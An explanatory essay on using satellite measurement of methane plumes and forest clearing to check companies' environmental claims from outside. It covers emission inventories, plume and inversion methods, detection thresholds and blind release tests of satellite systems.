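# Satellite measurement as an independent check on corporate environmental claims, and whether AI safety has an equivalent

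## What does it take to check a company's environmental claim from outside?

People with no access to a company's sites or books can now use satellite images and light spectra to check some of what it reports or promises about the environmental damage it does. Most of this work concerns methane escaping from oil and gas installations and tropical forest cleared for cattle and soy. Companies publish figures about their methane and sign pledges about forest.

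Methane, the main component of natural gas, is invisible and odorless, so a leak can go unnoticed for a long time. Over twenty years, methane traps about 80 times as much heat as the same mass of carbon dioxide, and it breaks down after about a dozen years, so cutting emissions is one of the faster ways to slow warming. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that oil, gas and coal production releases 124 million tonnes of methane a year, as the Hindustan Times reported in *Methane emissions from fossil fuels remained at record high levels in 2025* (2026). Fossil fuels account for around 35 percent of methane emissions from human activity.

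### How a company arrives at its methane figure

Most escaping methane never passes through a meter, so companies calculate it. In the United States, about 8,000 large facilities report to the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program. The program's rules for oil and gas, known as Subpart W, allow direct measurement, engineering calculation from measured inputs, and emission factors (EPA, 2024). For many sources, the company has some choice among these methods. An emission factor is an average rate. For example, researchers measure the gas escaping from a sample of valve controllers and publish the mean, which operators then apply to their own controllers of that type. The total across all equipment is called a bottom-up inventory.

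For gas-driven valve controllers the sum has four terms, as the text of the rule reprinted by the compliance publisher J. J. Keller (2023) shows:

annual methane = number of devices × emission factor per device-hour × methane share of the gas × hours in operation

The default for the last term is 8,760 hours, a full year. Reporting some sources takes even less information. For a small glycol dehydrator, a vessel that removes water from the gas, the same version of the rule (which predates amendments that took effect in 2025) sets a flat 73,400 cubic feet of methane a year. An operator with ten of these units reports 734,000 cubic feet, or about 14 tonnes, whatever their condition, unless it recovers or burns the gas. If a hatch on a nearby tank stuck open and released 100 kg of methane an hour, EPA's threshold for a super-emitter, it would exceed the reported yearly total for all ten dehydrators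 in under six days.

Such a figure can be wrong even when the operator reports honestly. The operator may count and multiply correctly, using a factor that is a fair average of the equipment researchers once sampled, while its own equipment is worse or better than that average. Some sources may also be missing from the list. In *Revisions and Confidentiality Determinations for Petroleum and Natural Gas Systems* (2024), EPA acknowledged that it had become aware of potentially significant sources for which Subpart W had no estimation method or no reporting requirement, including produced-water tanks, crankcase venting and abnormal large releases. It added these sources, with a threshold of 100 kg an hour for the large releases, and for the first time let companies use aircraft or satellite data to quantify them. In its announcement of the change, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Final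 Rule to Cut Methane Emissions*, EPA said recent studies showed that actual emissions were much greater than companies had historically reported. Factor-based estimates can also be too high. In basins that mainly produce oil, the satellite MethaneSAT measured less methane, on average, than the factor-based inventories show.

A company's reported methane can therefore change even when its leaks don't. The National Security Archive (2026), a research institute that obtains and publishes US government records, collected forecasts of how the revised Subpart W would change company totals. One industry consultant expected some companies to report four to ten times as much methane as before, while another put the rise at roughly 16 percent. The gas producer EQT has already cited the rule as one reason its reported methane rose in 2025. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) makes the same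 point about its voluntary reporting scheme, the Oil and Gas Methane Partnership 2.0 (OGMP 2.0). According to UNEP's October 2026 review, which the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color covered in *ONU* (2026), a rise in a member's methane intensity does not necessarily mean that its performance got worse, because better measurement picks up emissions that earlier estimates missed.

The reporting rules are unsettled. EPA proposed in *Reconsideration of the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program* (2025) to suspend most oil and gas reporting until 2034. It has not finalised the proposal, but in October 2026 it moved the deadline for reporting 2025 emissions to 10 March 2027, and two environmental groups sued over the delay, according to the National Law Review's *States Continue to Expand GHG Reporting as EPA Delays Federal Requirements Again* (2026). Several large companies and trade associations have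 asked EPA to keep the programme. The American Gas Association's stated reason is that its members use the data to show investors and customers that their emissions have fallen. The records that the National Security Archive obtained also show that industry groups pressed for more latitude in how companies calculate their emissions.

### Three kinds of claim

The evidence that would count against a company depends on what it has claimed. Some claims are about a level of emissions. The best known is in the Oil and Gas Decarbonization Charter, which companies launched at the COP28 climate conference in 2023 and which now has 57 signatories. Climate Action Tracker (2023) quotes the charter as "Aiming for Near-Zero Upstream Methane Emissions by 2030", where "upstream" means the wells and field installations. "Near-zero" means a methane intensity of 0.2 percent, a figure that comes from the Oil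 and Gas Climate Initiative (OGCI), a group of twelve large producers that also runs the charter's secretariat. OGCI divides the volume of methane emitted from the sites its members operate by the volume of gas they market. By that measure, its members were at 0.12 percent in 2024.

To refute a level claim, an outsider needs an estimate of total emissions from all the company's sites, based on enough days to support an annual average, with a margin of error that lies entirely above the 0.2 percent goal. A company that markets 10 billion cubic metres of gas a year can lose 20 million cubic metres and still meet that goal. This is roughly 13,500 tonnes of methane, or about 1.5 tonnes an hour averaged over the year and summed over every site. An outsider who records a single plume of 5 tonnes an hour has found something worth fixing, but that leak would need to run for nearly four months to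 use up the allowance on its own. The charter states an aim for 2030, so a measurement made before then can show that a signatory is off course but not that it is in breach. OGCI's 0.12 percent for 2024 is a statement of fact, which outsiders can in principle test now.

Other claims are about a change. OGCI (2025) reported that its members had cut their aggregate methane intensity by 62 percent since 2017. Some errors affect a claim like this less than they affect a claim about a level. If an inventory misses the same proportion of emissions in both years, the percentage is right even though both totals are wrong. Other errors affect it more. Suppose a company emits 200 units but its inventory contains only 100 of them, and it then replaces the equipment in the inventory and cuts those 100 units to 38. It reports a cut of 62 percent, but the true cut is 31 percent. Only measurements from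 both years, made with the same method, would show the true change, and nobody can go back and measure 2017. Rounding can also distort the percentage. OGCI describes its 2024 intensity as 14 percent lower than the year before, which matches the rounded figures of 0.14 and 0.12, but the more exact figures below its chart, 0.144 and 0.115, give a fall of 20 percent.

In a supply pledge, a meatpacker or grain trader promises to buy no cattle or soy from land cleared of forest after a cut-off date. The pledge applies to every purchase, so one well-documented case is enough to show a breach. A dated pair of satellite images can establish that someone cleared a given piece of land after the cut-off, but showing that cattle or soy from that land reached the company also requires property maps and sales or transport records, which satellites don't provide.

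### Outcomes and processes, audits and measurements

Much of what companies and their critics publish measures process, meaning what a company did or promised to do, rather than outcomes, such as tonnes of methane leaked or hectares of forest cleared. For *Pledges to Progress 2025* (2025), the IEA and its partners assessed 116 oil and gas companies on 25 metrics of the efforts they report. The charter's own status report of November 2026 also measures process, counting 39 signatories with methane action plans, 63 percent more than in 2024. allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026) notes that progress is still mostly a matter of corporate disclosures and commitments. Nigeria's national oil company is a signatory, and the charter also commits its members to end routine flaring, the burning-off of unwanted gas, by 2030. The article cites the World Bank's flaring tracker, which shows that the volume flared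 in Nigeria rose from 5.1 billion cubic metres in 2023 to 6.6 billion in 2025. A count of action plans would not have revealed this rise, although the national figure can't show which companies were responsible, since non-signatories operate there too.

Process measures can be useful because a company plans a repair before making it, so an observer can check early whether a plan exists. But these measures become misleading when readers mistake them for outcomes.

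Checks also differ in whether the company has to let the checker in. OGCI (2026) states that the accounting firm EY reviews and assures its data. This is useful because an auditor can find miscounted equipment or a site left off the list. But the auditor comes at the client's invitation and tests the figures against a method the client has chosen, so figures based on an emission factor that is too low can still pass. The client also chooses which sites to count. OGCI's intensity target covers only the sites its members operate, which leaves out fields where a member owns a share but another company runs the wells.

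Some companies go further and measure their own emissions. The Japanese producer INPEX compiles a bottom-up inventory, then flies drones around its higher-emitting sites to get a top-down estimate, which is a total inferred from the gas in the air. It compares the two and investigates discrepancies, as Trend reported in *INPEX achieves Gold Standard Reporting for methane emissions* (2026). OGMP 2.0 reserves its highest grade, Level 5, for this kind of reporting. OGMP 2.0 (2026) put the share of world oil and gas production at that level at 7 percent in 2024, and the share had reached 16 percent by UNEP's October 2026 review. Sites at Level 5 had an average intensity of about 0.1 percent in 2024, according to OGMP 2.0. That figure is encouraging but probably not representative, since companies with few leaks have the least reason to avoid measuring them.

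All of this still depends on the company's consent. In 2024 the Press Herald quoted Steve Hamburg, chief scientist of the Environmental Defense Fund, the group behind MethaneSAT, as saying that companies could say a lot about their emissions and "no one can prove them right or wrong". A satellite changes this because it passes over a gas field whether or not the operator agrees. The American Petroleum Institute, the main US industry association, replied in the same article that government regulators should verify third-party data. The request is fair, though the institute's members have an obvious interest in making it, because an outsider's instrument can also be wrong and a wrongly accused operator needs some way to show the error.

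### Five conditions for an outside check

No standards body has defined what an outside check of a company's environmental claim requires. The five conditions below are a working list drawn from the methane and forest cases, and another author might divide them differently.

1. The claim concerns an outcome with an agreed unit. Kilograms of methane an hour and hectares of cleared forest qualify, and a count of action plans does not.
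2. Outsiders can sense the outcome without permission. Methane absorbs sunlight at known infrared wavelengths, so an instrument in orbit can detect it above a site that no inspector may enter.
3. The instrument's error is known from tests against the truth. Researchers release methane through a metered pipe, keep the rate to themselves, and compare the satellite analysts' estimates with the meter.
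4. Someone can tie the result to a company. MethaneSAT found no basin that met the 0.2 percent goal, but a basin usually has many operators.
5. The data are public. OGCI runs a satellite campaign of its own and takes the results to local operators in confidence, as it explains in *Leading the Industry*, so nobody else can use them to test a claim.

A check that fails one of these can still be worth having. If the average intensity of a basin is above 0.2 percent, at least one operator there must be above it, even if nobody can say which. OGCI's confidential campaign also seems to have done some good. OGCI reports that operators in Kazakhstan, Algeria and Egypt eliminated plumes with a combined rate of 3,200 kg an hour. But a gas buyer or a regulator cannot use the campaign to find out whether a company's published figure is true.

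### Where the means came from

Satellite monitoring of forests came first. The United States launched the first Landsat satellite in 1972, and Brazil's National Institute for Space Research has used Landsat images since 1988 for a yearly survey of clear-cutting in the Amazon. For most of that time users had to buy the images scene by scene, so only governments and well-funded laboratories could afford large surveys. In 2008 the US Geological Survey made the archive free, and anyone with a computer could then compare the same piece of land across decades.

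Methane took longer to track from space because it is invisible in ordinary images. The European spectrometer SCIAMACHY made the first satellite observations in the early 2000s, and its first results, in 2005, helped researchers characterise natural and human sources. Its resolution was too coarse to identify individual sites (Polytechnique Insights, *Satellite images reveal the extent of methane leaks across the world*, 2025). The Japanese GOSAT and European IASI missions followed with finer data. Since 2017 another European instrument, TROPOMI, has mapped methane globally every day, in pixels of 5.5 by 7 kilometres. These are far larger than Landsat's pixels, which are 30 metres across and can show the edge of a new pasture. One TROPOMI pixel covers more than 38 square kilometres, enough to include several companies' wells in a busy oil field.

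## How does a satellite measure a methane leak?

Satellites detect methane by measuring the sunlight it absorbs. Sunlight passes down through the atmosphere, reflects off the ground and travels back up to the satellite. On the way, methane absorbs some of it at particular wavelengths in the shortwave infrared, three to four times longer than those of visible light. *Quantifying methane emissions from the global scale down to point sources* (Jacob, Varon and colleagues, 2022), a review, gives two usable groups of wavelengths, one around 1.65 micrometres and a stronger one around 2.3. A spectrometer on the satellite separates the returning light by wavelength, and the more methane there was along the path, the darker the spectrum is at those wavelengths.

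The method needs reflected sunlight, so it doesn't work at night or through cloud. Measurement is also difficult over forest canopy and open water, which reflect little shortwave infrared. Over the sea, some satellites can compensate by pointing at the patch where the sun glints off the surface.

### From a spectrum to a column of methane

The spectrum gives the amount of methane in a column of air from the ground to the top of the atmosphere, with almost no information about the height of the gas. Analysts divide that amount by the amount of dry air in the column to get a concentration in parts per billion (ppb). Without this step, a valley would appear to hold more methane than the hill beside it simply because the valley has more air above it.

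Haze, dust and thin cloud complicate this step. They scatter light and so change the length of its path, and a longer path darkens the spectrum just as extra methane would. One remedy is to model the scattering and the brightness of the ground together with the methane. TROPOMI's operational method does this, but according to Jacob and colleagues it yields a usable value for only 3 percent of observations over land. MethaneSAT used a shortcut that relies on carbon dioxide, which absorbs at neighbouring wavelengths. Chan Miller, Roche and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Operational XCH4 Retrievals from MethaneSAT*:

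methane concentration = (methane column ÷ carbon dioxide column) × expected carbon dioxide concentration

Scattering changes the light path for methane and carbon dioxide by nearly the same proportion, so dividing the methane column by the carbon dioxide column cancels most of the error. The method also requires an accurate estimate of the carbon dioxide concentration, which comes from a model. Carbon dioxide makes up about 425 parts per million of the air. If a power plant raises it locally by 2 parts per million and the model leaves this out, the methane figure comes out about 0.5 percent too low, or 9 parts per billion. Chan Miller and colleagues consider this the most challenging remaining error, though they found such conditions infrequent.

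An error of 9 ppb matters because the signal is small. The background level of methane in air is about 1,850 ppb, or roughly 10 grams above each square metre of ground. Jacob and colleagues assume that a typical US oil and gas basin emits half a kilogram an hour from each square kilometre, and calculate that in a light wind this adds only about 2 ppb over an area 100 km across. The Permian Basin in Texas and New Mexico, one of the world's most productive oil regions, adds around 50 ppb in TROPOMI's monthly averages, which is still less than 3 percent of the background.

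### Pixel size and the kinds of instrument

The measured excess from a single leak is larger in a smaller pixel, because the instrument averages over all the air above the area the pixel covers. For a leak of 1 tonne an hour in a wind of 2 metres a second, simple arithmetic gives an excess of 5 or 6 grams per square metre in a pixel 25 metres wide, more than half the background. The true figure would be lower, since turbulence carries gas out of the pixel faster than the wind alone. In a TROPOMI pixel, about 6 km wide, the same leak adds 0.02 grams per square metre. This is 0.2 percent of the background, below TROPOMI's typical random error of 0.8 percent.

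Smaller pixels collect less light, however, and separating that light into narrow wavelength bands leaves even less in each band. Designers therefore have to trade small pixels, fine wavelength resolution and wide coverage against one another.

Point-source imagers have pixels small enough to show a plume's shape and locate its source. GHGSat's satellites keep their instruments pointed at a target as they pass over, which gathers enough light for fine wavelength resolution, but each scene is only 12 km across. The Carbon Mapper programme's Tanager satellite covers a somewhat wider strip with coarser wavelength resolution.

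Area flux mappers measure concentrations more precisely over much larger areas, and analysts use them to estimate a region's total emissions. MethaneSAT, which operated from March 2024 to June 2025, had far smaller pixels than TROPOMI. It turned from one chosen region to the next, spending 32 seconds on each, whereas TROPOMI covers the globe daily.

Sentinel-2 and Landsat are general land imagers that were not designed to detect methane. Each has one broad channel in the 2.3-micrometre region, which methane darkens slightly. Analysts look for this darkening by comparing the channel with a neighbouring one, or with an image of the same place on a day without a plume. Changes in soil or vegetation can also darken the channel, so the method works best over bright, uniform ground such as desert, and only for very large leaks.

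| Instrument | Kind | Pixel size | Width of swath or scene | Wavelength resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GHGSat | Point-source imager | 25 × 25 m | 12 km | 0.3 nm |
| Tanager | Point-source imager | 30 × 30 m | 18 km | 6 nm |
| TROPOMI | Area flux mapper | 5.5 × 7 km | about 2,600 km | 0.25 nm |
| MethaneSAT | Area flux mapper | 110 × 400 m | 220 km, more at an angle | 0.23 nm |
| Sentinel-2 | Land imager | 20 × 20 m | 290 km | 200 nm |
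| Landsat 8 and 9 | Land imager | 30 × 30 m | 185 km | 200 nm |

Most of these specifications come from Jacob and colleagues and from Chan Miller and colleagues. The swath widths of the land imagers come from *Single-blind test of nine methane-sensing satellite systems from three continents* (Sherwin, El Abbadi and colleagues, 2024), which compared satellite estimates with metered releases. The values for Tanager are pre-launch design values.

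### From a plume to kilograms an hour

An image of a plume shows how much extra methane was in the air at one moment. To get a rate, an analyst also needs to know how long the gas stays in the visible plume. If the wind clears it in five minutes, the source must be replacing the whole mass every five minutes. This is the idea behind the integrated mass enhancement method, for which Varon, Jacob and colleagues (2018) worked out a physical basis in *Quantifying methane point sources from fine-scale satellite observations of atmospheric methane plumes*. Hakkarainen, Ialongo and colleagues (2025), who propose a variant in *Linear integrated mass enhancement*, still describe the original as the state of the art. The formula is

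Q = U × IME / L

where Q is the emission rate, U an effective wind speed, IME the excess mass of methane in the plume, and L the plume's length.

The analyst first decides which pixels belong to the plume. Varon and colleagues sample the background, including its noise, upwind of the source. For each pixel, they then test whether the values in the surrounding five-by-five block differ from the background at 95 percent confidence. The pixels that pass, after some smoothing, form the plume. Multiplying each pixel's excess by its area and adding up the results gives the IME. For L, Varon and colleagues use the square root of the plume's area, while other groups use the distance from the source to the far end of the plume. Either works if the effective wind speed was derived using the same definition of L.

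Suppose the plume covers one square kilometre and holds on average half a gram of excess methane per square metre, which is 5 percent of the background. The IME is then 500 kg and L is 1,000 metres. With an effective wind of 3 metres a second, the gas takes 333 seconds to clear, so

Q = 3 × 500 / 1,000 = 1.5 kg a second, or 5.4 tonnes an hour.

The 500 kg and the 1,000 metres came from the satellite, but the wind speed, U, usually comes from a weather model. Any percentage error in U causes the same percentage error in the estimated leak rate, however good the image. If the analyst's figure for U is 30 percent too high, at 3.9 metres a second, the estimate rises to 7.0 tonnes an hour, and if it is 30 percent too low, the estimate falls to 3.8.

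The error is a little smaller than this in practice, because U is an effective wind, not the wind that a weather station would record. Turbulence spreads a plume in every direction, so Varon and colleagues had to work out how the effective wind relates to the wind 10 metres above the ground. They simulated 3,600 snapshots of plumes with known emission rates, fitted the relation on two-thirds of them and tested it on the rest. They found that the effective wind rises only with the logarithm of the 10-metre wind, since the dense gas near the source stays visible even in a strong wind. A 30 percent error in the 10-metre wind therefore produces an error of less than 30 percent in the rate.

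Jacob and colleagues put the usual limit on precision at around 30 percent, but the wind error can easily be larger. When Varon and colleagues compared a global weather database with measurements at ten US airports, they estimated a typical error of 2 to 2.5 metres a second over the short life of a plume, which is as much as the wind speed itself in a light breeze. They calculated that using the database would add an error of 15 to 50 percent to the emission rate, with the largest errors in weak winds. With a wind gauge at the site, the error for a leak of 2 tonnes an hour was about 0.2 to 0.4 tonnes an hour, depending on the instrument's precision. These figures come from simulations over flat ground, and real sites may well be harder. Jacob and colleagues also point out that weak winds make a plume easier to detect, because the gas accumulates, but make its emission rate harder to calculate.

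The test by Sherwin and colleagues included a stage designed to separate wind error from all other errors. Analysts first submitted estimates using winds from a weather model, then received readings from a wind gauge at the release site and could revise their estimates.

Other ways of calculating the rate have their own weaknesses. The textbook model of a smokestack plume, which assumes a smooth bell-shaped spread around the wind direction, fails because methane plumes are too small and ragged for the turbulence to average out. Another method multiplies the wind speed by the methane along a line drawn across the plume. It is physically simpler, but Varon and colleagues found it more sensitive to wind, with an added error of 30 to 65 percent when the wind came from the database. A more recent approach infers the wind speed from the plume's shape, since strong winds make plumes long and thin.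 Jacob and colleagues report that a neural network trained to do this reached an average precision of 17 percent on simulated aircraft images. At the time of their review, nobody had applied it to satellite images, which have coarser pixels.

### From a region's air to a map of emissions

The plume method works only when a plume has visible edges. Thousands of small leaks across an oil field raise the methane concentration slightly across the whole area, so analysts can't outline each leak's plume and calculate its mass. Instead, they work backwards from the measured concentrations to the set of emissions that would best explain them, which is called inversion.

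Williams, Benmergui and colleagues (2026) published MethaneSAT's version in *Methane intensity and emissions across major oil and gas basins*. With some terms combined, the model is

observed columns = transport matrix × surface emissions + background

The transport matrix is a large table. Each entry is how much one observed column would rise if one square of ground emitted an extra unit of methane. A computer model calculates the entries by releasing imaginary particles at the location of each observation and tracing them backwards on the wind for up to 28 hours, recording the ground they passed over. The model treats emissions as constant during that time.

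Two squares of ground, A and B, and two observations are enough to show the principle. The air at the first observation has passed over A only, and each tonne an hour from A raises the methane column there by 2 ppb. The air at the second has passed over both squares, and each tonne an hour adds 1 ppb if it comes from A and 2 ppb if it comes from B. The background is 1,900 ppb, and the instrument reads 1,906 ppb at the first observation and 1,911 ppb at the second. The first reading is 6 ppb above the background, so A must emit 3 tonnes an hour. The second is 11 ppb above it. A accounts for 3 ppb of that, which leaves 8 ppb from B, so B must emit 4 tonnes an hour.

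If the background were really 1,901 ppb, the answers would be 2.5 and 3.75, and the total would drop from 7 tonnes an hour to 6.25. An error of one part in 1,900 in the background changes the total by 11 percent, which is why the model estimates the background along with the emissions. It also allows for sources up to 300 km outside the scene, whose methane blows in and could otherwise be mistaken for local leakage.

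A real scene is much larger and can be 220 km across. A single MethaneSAT pixel has a random error of about 30 ppb, several times the signal from most basins. Averaging the 90 or so pixels in a block 2 km on a side reduces this to about 3 ppb. Analysts then estimate emissions on a grid of squares 4 km on a side, so a 220 km scene has around 12,000 averaged observations and 3,000 unknown emission rates. Neighbouring squares affect the same columns in nearly the same way, so many different maps of emissions fit the readings about equally well, even though there are more observations than unknowns.

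### What the prior and the weather contribute

Bayesian inference deals with this by combining the observations with a prior, which is a statement of what emissions were plausible before anyone looked at the data. For one square of ground, in the simplest case, the result is

estimate = prior + k × (estimate from the data alone − prior)

where k lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much the observations determine the answer. Say the prior is 10 tonnes an hour and the data alone point to 20. With k at 0.9 the estimate is 19, and with k at 0.2 it is 12. In the second case, the satellite has added rather little to what the analyst already assumed. Jacob and colleagues describe how inversions of TROPOMI data can report this quantity square by square, and it is worth looking for when a map shows emissions in fine detail.

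MethaneSAT's prior excludes negative emissions and allows for a few very large ones. A computer generates 4,000 maps that are consistent with both the prior and the observations. The published rate for each square is the average of its 4,000 values, and their spread gives the margin of error.

MethaneSAT's early products used the same prior everywhere, which caused errors in scenes with low emissions. The *Overview of MethaneSAT algorithm versions* from MethaneSAT (2026) explains that because emissions could not go below zero, noise produced a small positive emission across the whole scene. This hardly matters in a busy oil field, but if each of 3,000 squares gains a spurious 10 kg an hour, the total rises by 30 tonnes an hour, about as much as Williams and colleagues attribute to all oil and gas in California's San Joaquin region. Quality checks then rejected many scenes with low emissions.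 An interim version removed the squares that probably emitted nothing, but its upper bounds may have been too low.

Version 1.0.0, released in July 2026, replaced the uniform prior with one based on an earlier inversion of TROPOMI data. The new prior should make the estimated locations of emissions more accurate, but MethaneSAT's results are no longer fully independent of TROPOMI's, so agreement between the two is somewhat weaker evidence that both are right. The release also corrected an error in the model's sensitivity that had inflated emissions estimates by about 3 percent, and the team is reprocessing every scene.

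Weather enters the calculation through the transport matrix. If the modelled wind is too fast, methane clears too quickly in the model, so the inversion overestimates the emissions needed to produce the measured columns. An error in wind direction puts emissions in the wrong square, which distorts a county's figure more than a basin's total. MethaneSAT (2026), in its notes for users, lists errors in wind speed and direction among the largest sources of error, along with errors in the measured concentrations. The 4,000 maps do not fully capture the wind error, because they all use the same weather data. The team therefore advises users to widen the margin by 20 percent of the mean estimate. That figure is a judgement about the weather data, since the inversion cannot be used to measure the error in its own winds. Knapp, Benmergui and colleagues (2026), in *MethaneSAT*, give the typical uncertainty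 on a regional total from a single pass as 30 percent, which happens to match the usual figure for a single plume.

### Dividing the total between oil and gas, farms and landfills

An inversion gives the total methane from each square of ground, whatever its source, because methane from a cow absorbs the same light as methane from a gas well. To work out how much comes from oil and gas, Williams and colleagues rely on the bottom-up inventories that satellites are supposed to check.

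The methane total that MethaneSAT measures in a region is divided among sectors in proportion to earlier estimates. Each sector's estimate is the sum of the figures in two inventories and any plumes that Carbon Mapper has observed at least three times. Suppose one inventory lists 3 tonnes an hour from oil and gas, 2 from farms and 1 from landfills, and the other lists 2, 1 and 0. Carbon Mapper has also repeatedly observed a plume of 1 tonne an hour at a gas plant. The sums are 6 for oil and gas, 3 for farms and 1 for landfills, or 60, 30 and 10 percent. If MethaneSAT measures 15 tonnes an hour, 9 are assigned to oil and gas, 4.5 to farms and 1.5 to landfills.

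This works well where one industry dominates. In the Permian, Williams and colleagues attribute 90 percent of emissions to oil and gas, with a range of 64 to 100 percent. In the Eagle Ford region of Texas and Mexico, which also has livestock and coal, they attribute 70 percent, with a wider range of 41 to 99 percent. They calculate these ranges by randomly varying the inventories, assuming a standard error of 50 percent in the figures for each square. Outside North America, where maps of oil and gas equipment are less complete, they first average the oil and gas inventories over areas four times as wide. Where a square emits more than 100 times what the inventories contain, they label the source unknown.

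Random variation of this kind does not account for an inventory that is consistently too high or too low. Suppose oil and gas in some area really emit 10 tonnes an hour and farms emit 5, but the inventories list 5 for each. The satellite correctly measures a total of 15. Because the inventories list equal amounts, an equal split gives oil and gas 7.5 tonnes an hour, which is above the inventory figure but still a quarter below the true one. The missing 2.5 tonnes are attributed to the farms. A measured total can therefore expose an inventory that is too low, but a figure for oil and gas alone, and any methane intensity calculated from it, keeps part of the inventory's error.

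## Which leaks do satellites catch, and which do they miss?

A satellite detects a leak only if it passes over in daylight and clear weather while gas is escaping fast enough for the instrument to register it. A large leak that runs for months will probably meet these conditions at some point. Small or occasional leaks often don't, so a list of leaks found from space over-represents large, persistent sources in dry places.

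### Detection thresholds and revisit rates

An instrument's detection threshold is the emission rate above which it reliably detects a source under stated conditions, and its revisit rate is how often it observes the same place. Instruments that regularly cover the whole globe tend to have high thresholds. TROPOMI observes almost the whole globe daily, but a single source has to release about 25 tonnes of methane an hour to stand out in its wide pixels. Researchers call sources of that size ultra-emitters. Tanager's threshold is about 250 times lower, but its operators have to choose where to point it.

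The usual detection limit given for Tanager, 100 kg an hour, comes from Carbon Mapper (2026), the non-profit organisation that publishes the satellite's methane data. Tanager can detect leaks of that size, but field results suggest that it misses many of them. *Unlocking credible space-based methane sensing through a year-long single-blind test*, a preprint on a large 2025 test, includes a count of the plumes that Tanager had found in the Permian Basin, 762 of which had an estimated emission rate. Small leaks are more common than large ones there, so the count should keep rising as the rate falls, but it levels off between 400 and 200 kg an hour and drops sharply below 200.

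The table gives thresholds in kilograms per hour. The figures for PRISMA, GHGSat and the two land imagers are estimates that Sherwin and colleagues collected from earlier work. PRISMA is an Italian research satellite, and WorldView-3 is a commercial one with very small pixels.

| Instrument | Detection threshold (kg an hour) | Conditions attached to the figure | Revisit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TROPOMI | about 25,000 | Clear sky; too insensitive for the Arizona release tests | Daily |
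| Landsat 8 and 9 | 1,000–5,000 | Bright, uniform ground; smallest release found in the 2021 and 2022 tests was about 1,400 | 16 days each, 8 days as a pair |
| Sentinel-2 | 1,000–5,000 | Bright, uniform ground; smallest release found in those tests was 1,050 | 10 days for each satellite |
| PRISMA | 500–2,000 | Found a release of 410 in desert, at a known location | At most every 7 days, on request |
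| GHGSat | 100–200 | Clear sky; found a release of 200 in desert, at a known location | 1–2 days at the 2025 test site |
| Tanager-1 | 100 | Carbon Mapper's figure; detections in the Permian thin out below 200–400 | About weekly at the 2025 test site |
| WorldView-3 | under 100 | One team found a release of 33 in desert, at a known location; two more cautious teams found only those above 500 | About weekly at the 2025 test site |

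The revisit rates for the last three apply to a site that their operators had agreed to photograph. GHGSat has sixteen satellites and could return to the test site every day or two, but it may never observe a gas field that no customer has asked about. Capacity is growing. A second Tanager went into orbit on 1 October 2026, and California's regulators can now check for plumes twice as often, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A new satellite to track a powerful climate change driver launches* (2026).

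### The first release tests

The best evidence for these figures comes from single-blind tests, in which researchers release a measured amount of natural gas from a stack as a satellite passes over. On some passes they release nothing, and the analysts don't learn which ones until they have submitted their answers.

Sherwin, Rutherford and colleagues (2023), in *Single-blind validation of space-based point-source detection and quantification of onshore methane emissions*, reported the first such test of satellites. The test ran for 19 days in the Arizona desert in 2021 and involved five satellites and five teams of analysts. The teams found 71 percent of the emissions, which ranged from 0.2 to 7.2 tonnes an hour, and three-quarters of their estimates were within 50 percent of the metered rate. The oil company ExxonMobil supported the work and supplied some of the collaborators, according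 to Stanford NGI's *A new preprint, jointly supported by NGI, ExxonMobil, and the Stanford Strategic Energy Alliance*.

The second test, which Sherwin and colleagues published in 2024, was harder, with no release larger than about 1.5 tonnes an hour. It covered 82 overpasses by nine satellite systems over two months in late 2022. Six teams submitted 134 answers. They correctly reported a plume 46 times and no plume 34 times, and missed a real release 41 times. In the other 13 cases the satellite had not taken an image, because of technical faults, scheduling problems or misunderstandings. The paper's figure of 58 percent correct answers appears to count the missing images and a few that the teams withdrew. Where there was an image, the teams were right 66 percent of the time, but they found only 53 percent of the real releases.

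No one in either test reported methane when there was none, so a plume in the published data was probably real. But the absence of a plume was only weak evidence that there was no leak.

More than half the misses in the second test involved Sentinel-2 and Landsat, whose detection thresholds are close to the size of the largest release. Results also depended on who analysed the images. The German company Orbio Earth found every release that anyone could reasonably have expected to see in Sentinel-2's images, while a team from Nanjing University found none.

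The estimated rates were less accurate than in the first test, with 55 percent falling within 50 percent of the metered value. The teams were also overconfident, as their 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value 70 percent of the time instead of 95. After the teams received wind readings from the site, their estimates followed the meter more closely, and R² (a measure of fit for which 1 is perfect) rose from 0.59 to 0.77. But they also narrowed their intervals too much, so only 52 percent contained the true value.

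One company, Maxar, learned from the results that its estimates were about 2.3 times too high, because it had misread an outdated table of how methane absorbs light. It could not easily have found that error by measuring real leaks, since nobody knows their true rates.

A 2024 test in France produced too little satellite data to establish how often satellites detect leaks in a cloudier climate. *Controlled release testing of commercially available methane emission measurement technologies* (McManemin, Juéry and colleagues, 2026) evaluated eight commercial systems at a site owned by the oil company TotalEnergies. GHGSat, the only satellite operator tested, submitted an estimate for just one release, of 210 kg an hour, and correctly reported that gas was escaping.

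### The year-long test of 2025

The largest test ran throughout 2025, again in Arizona, and *Nature* published the results in October 2026. *Satellites accurately detect methane emissions in large-scale test* (Heath, 2026) reports that researchers timed 481 releases to overpasses by 11 satellites, and that 15 teams from nine countries analysed the images. With few clouds and moderate wind, the instruments reliably detected plumes from about 50 to 200 kg an hour. According to the Italian outlet Global Science, 92 to 100 percent of answers were correct for sensors designed for methane, and 62 to 88 percent for sensors designed for other purposes.

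The two dedicated systems, GHGSat and Tanager, scored 92 and 100 percent. These scores are easy to misread because most passes included a release. According to *Unlocking credible space-based methane sensing*, a team that answered "leak" every time would have scored about 85 percent on GHGSat's images and 86 percent on Tanager's. The counts of releases found are more informative. Carbon Mapper's analysts found all 31 of the releases that Tanager imaged clearly, and GHGSat found 47 of 51, so both are good at finding leaks of the sizes tested.

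There is much less evidence on false alarms. GHGSat had one false alarm in nine images taken when no gas was being released, and Carbon Mapper had none in five. Five images are too few to rule out even an implausibly high rate for Carbon Mapper. If it raised false alarms 45 percent of the time, it would still get all five right about one time in twenty.

For satellites designed for other work, the results depended heavily on how cautious the analysts were. The International Methane Emissions Observatory (IMEO), a UNEP body that alerts governments to large leaks, analysed Sentinel-2 images and reported only 1 of 63 releases, with no false alarms in 59 images that contained no release. Orbio Earth found 38 of 50 releases in its Sentinel-2 images but also reported a plume in 23 of 42 images without one. Most of the releases IMEO analysed were probably below Sentinel-2's detection threshold,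 which would explain most of its misses. An outsider who wants to accuse a company of leaking is safer missing leaks than raising false alarms, but an inspector who can visit the site might prefer to catch more leaks and accept some false alarms.

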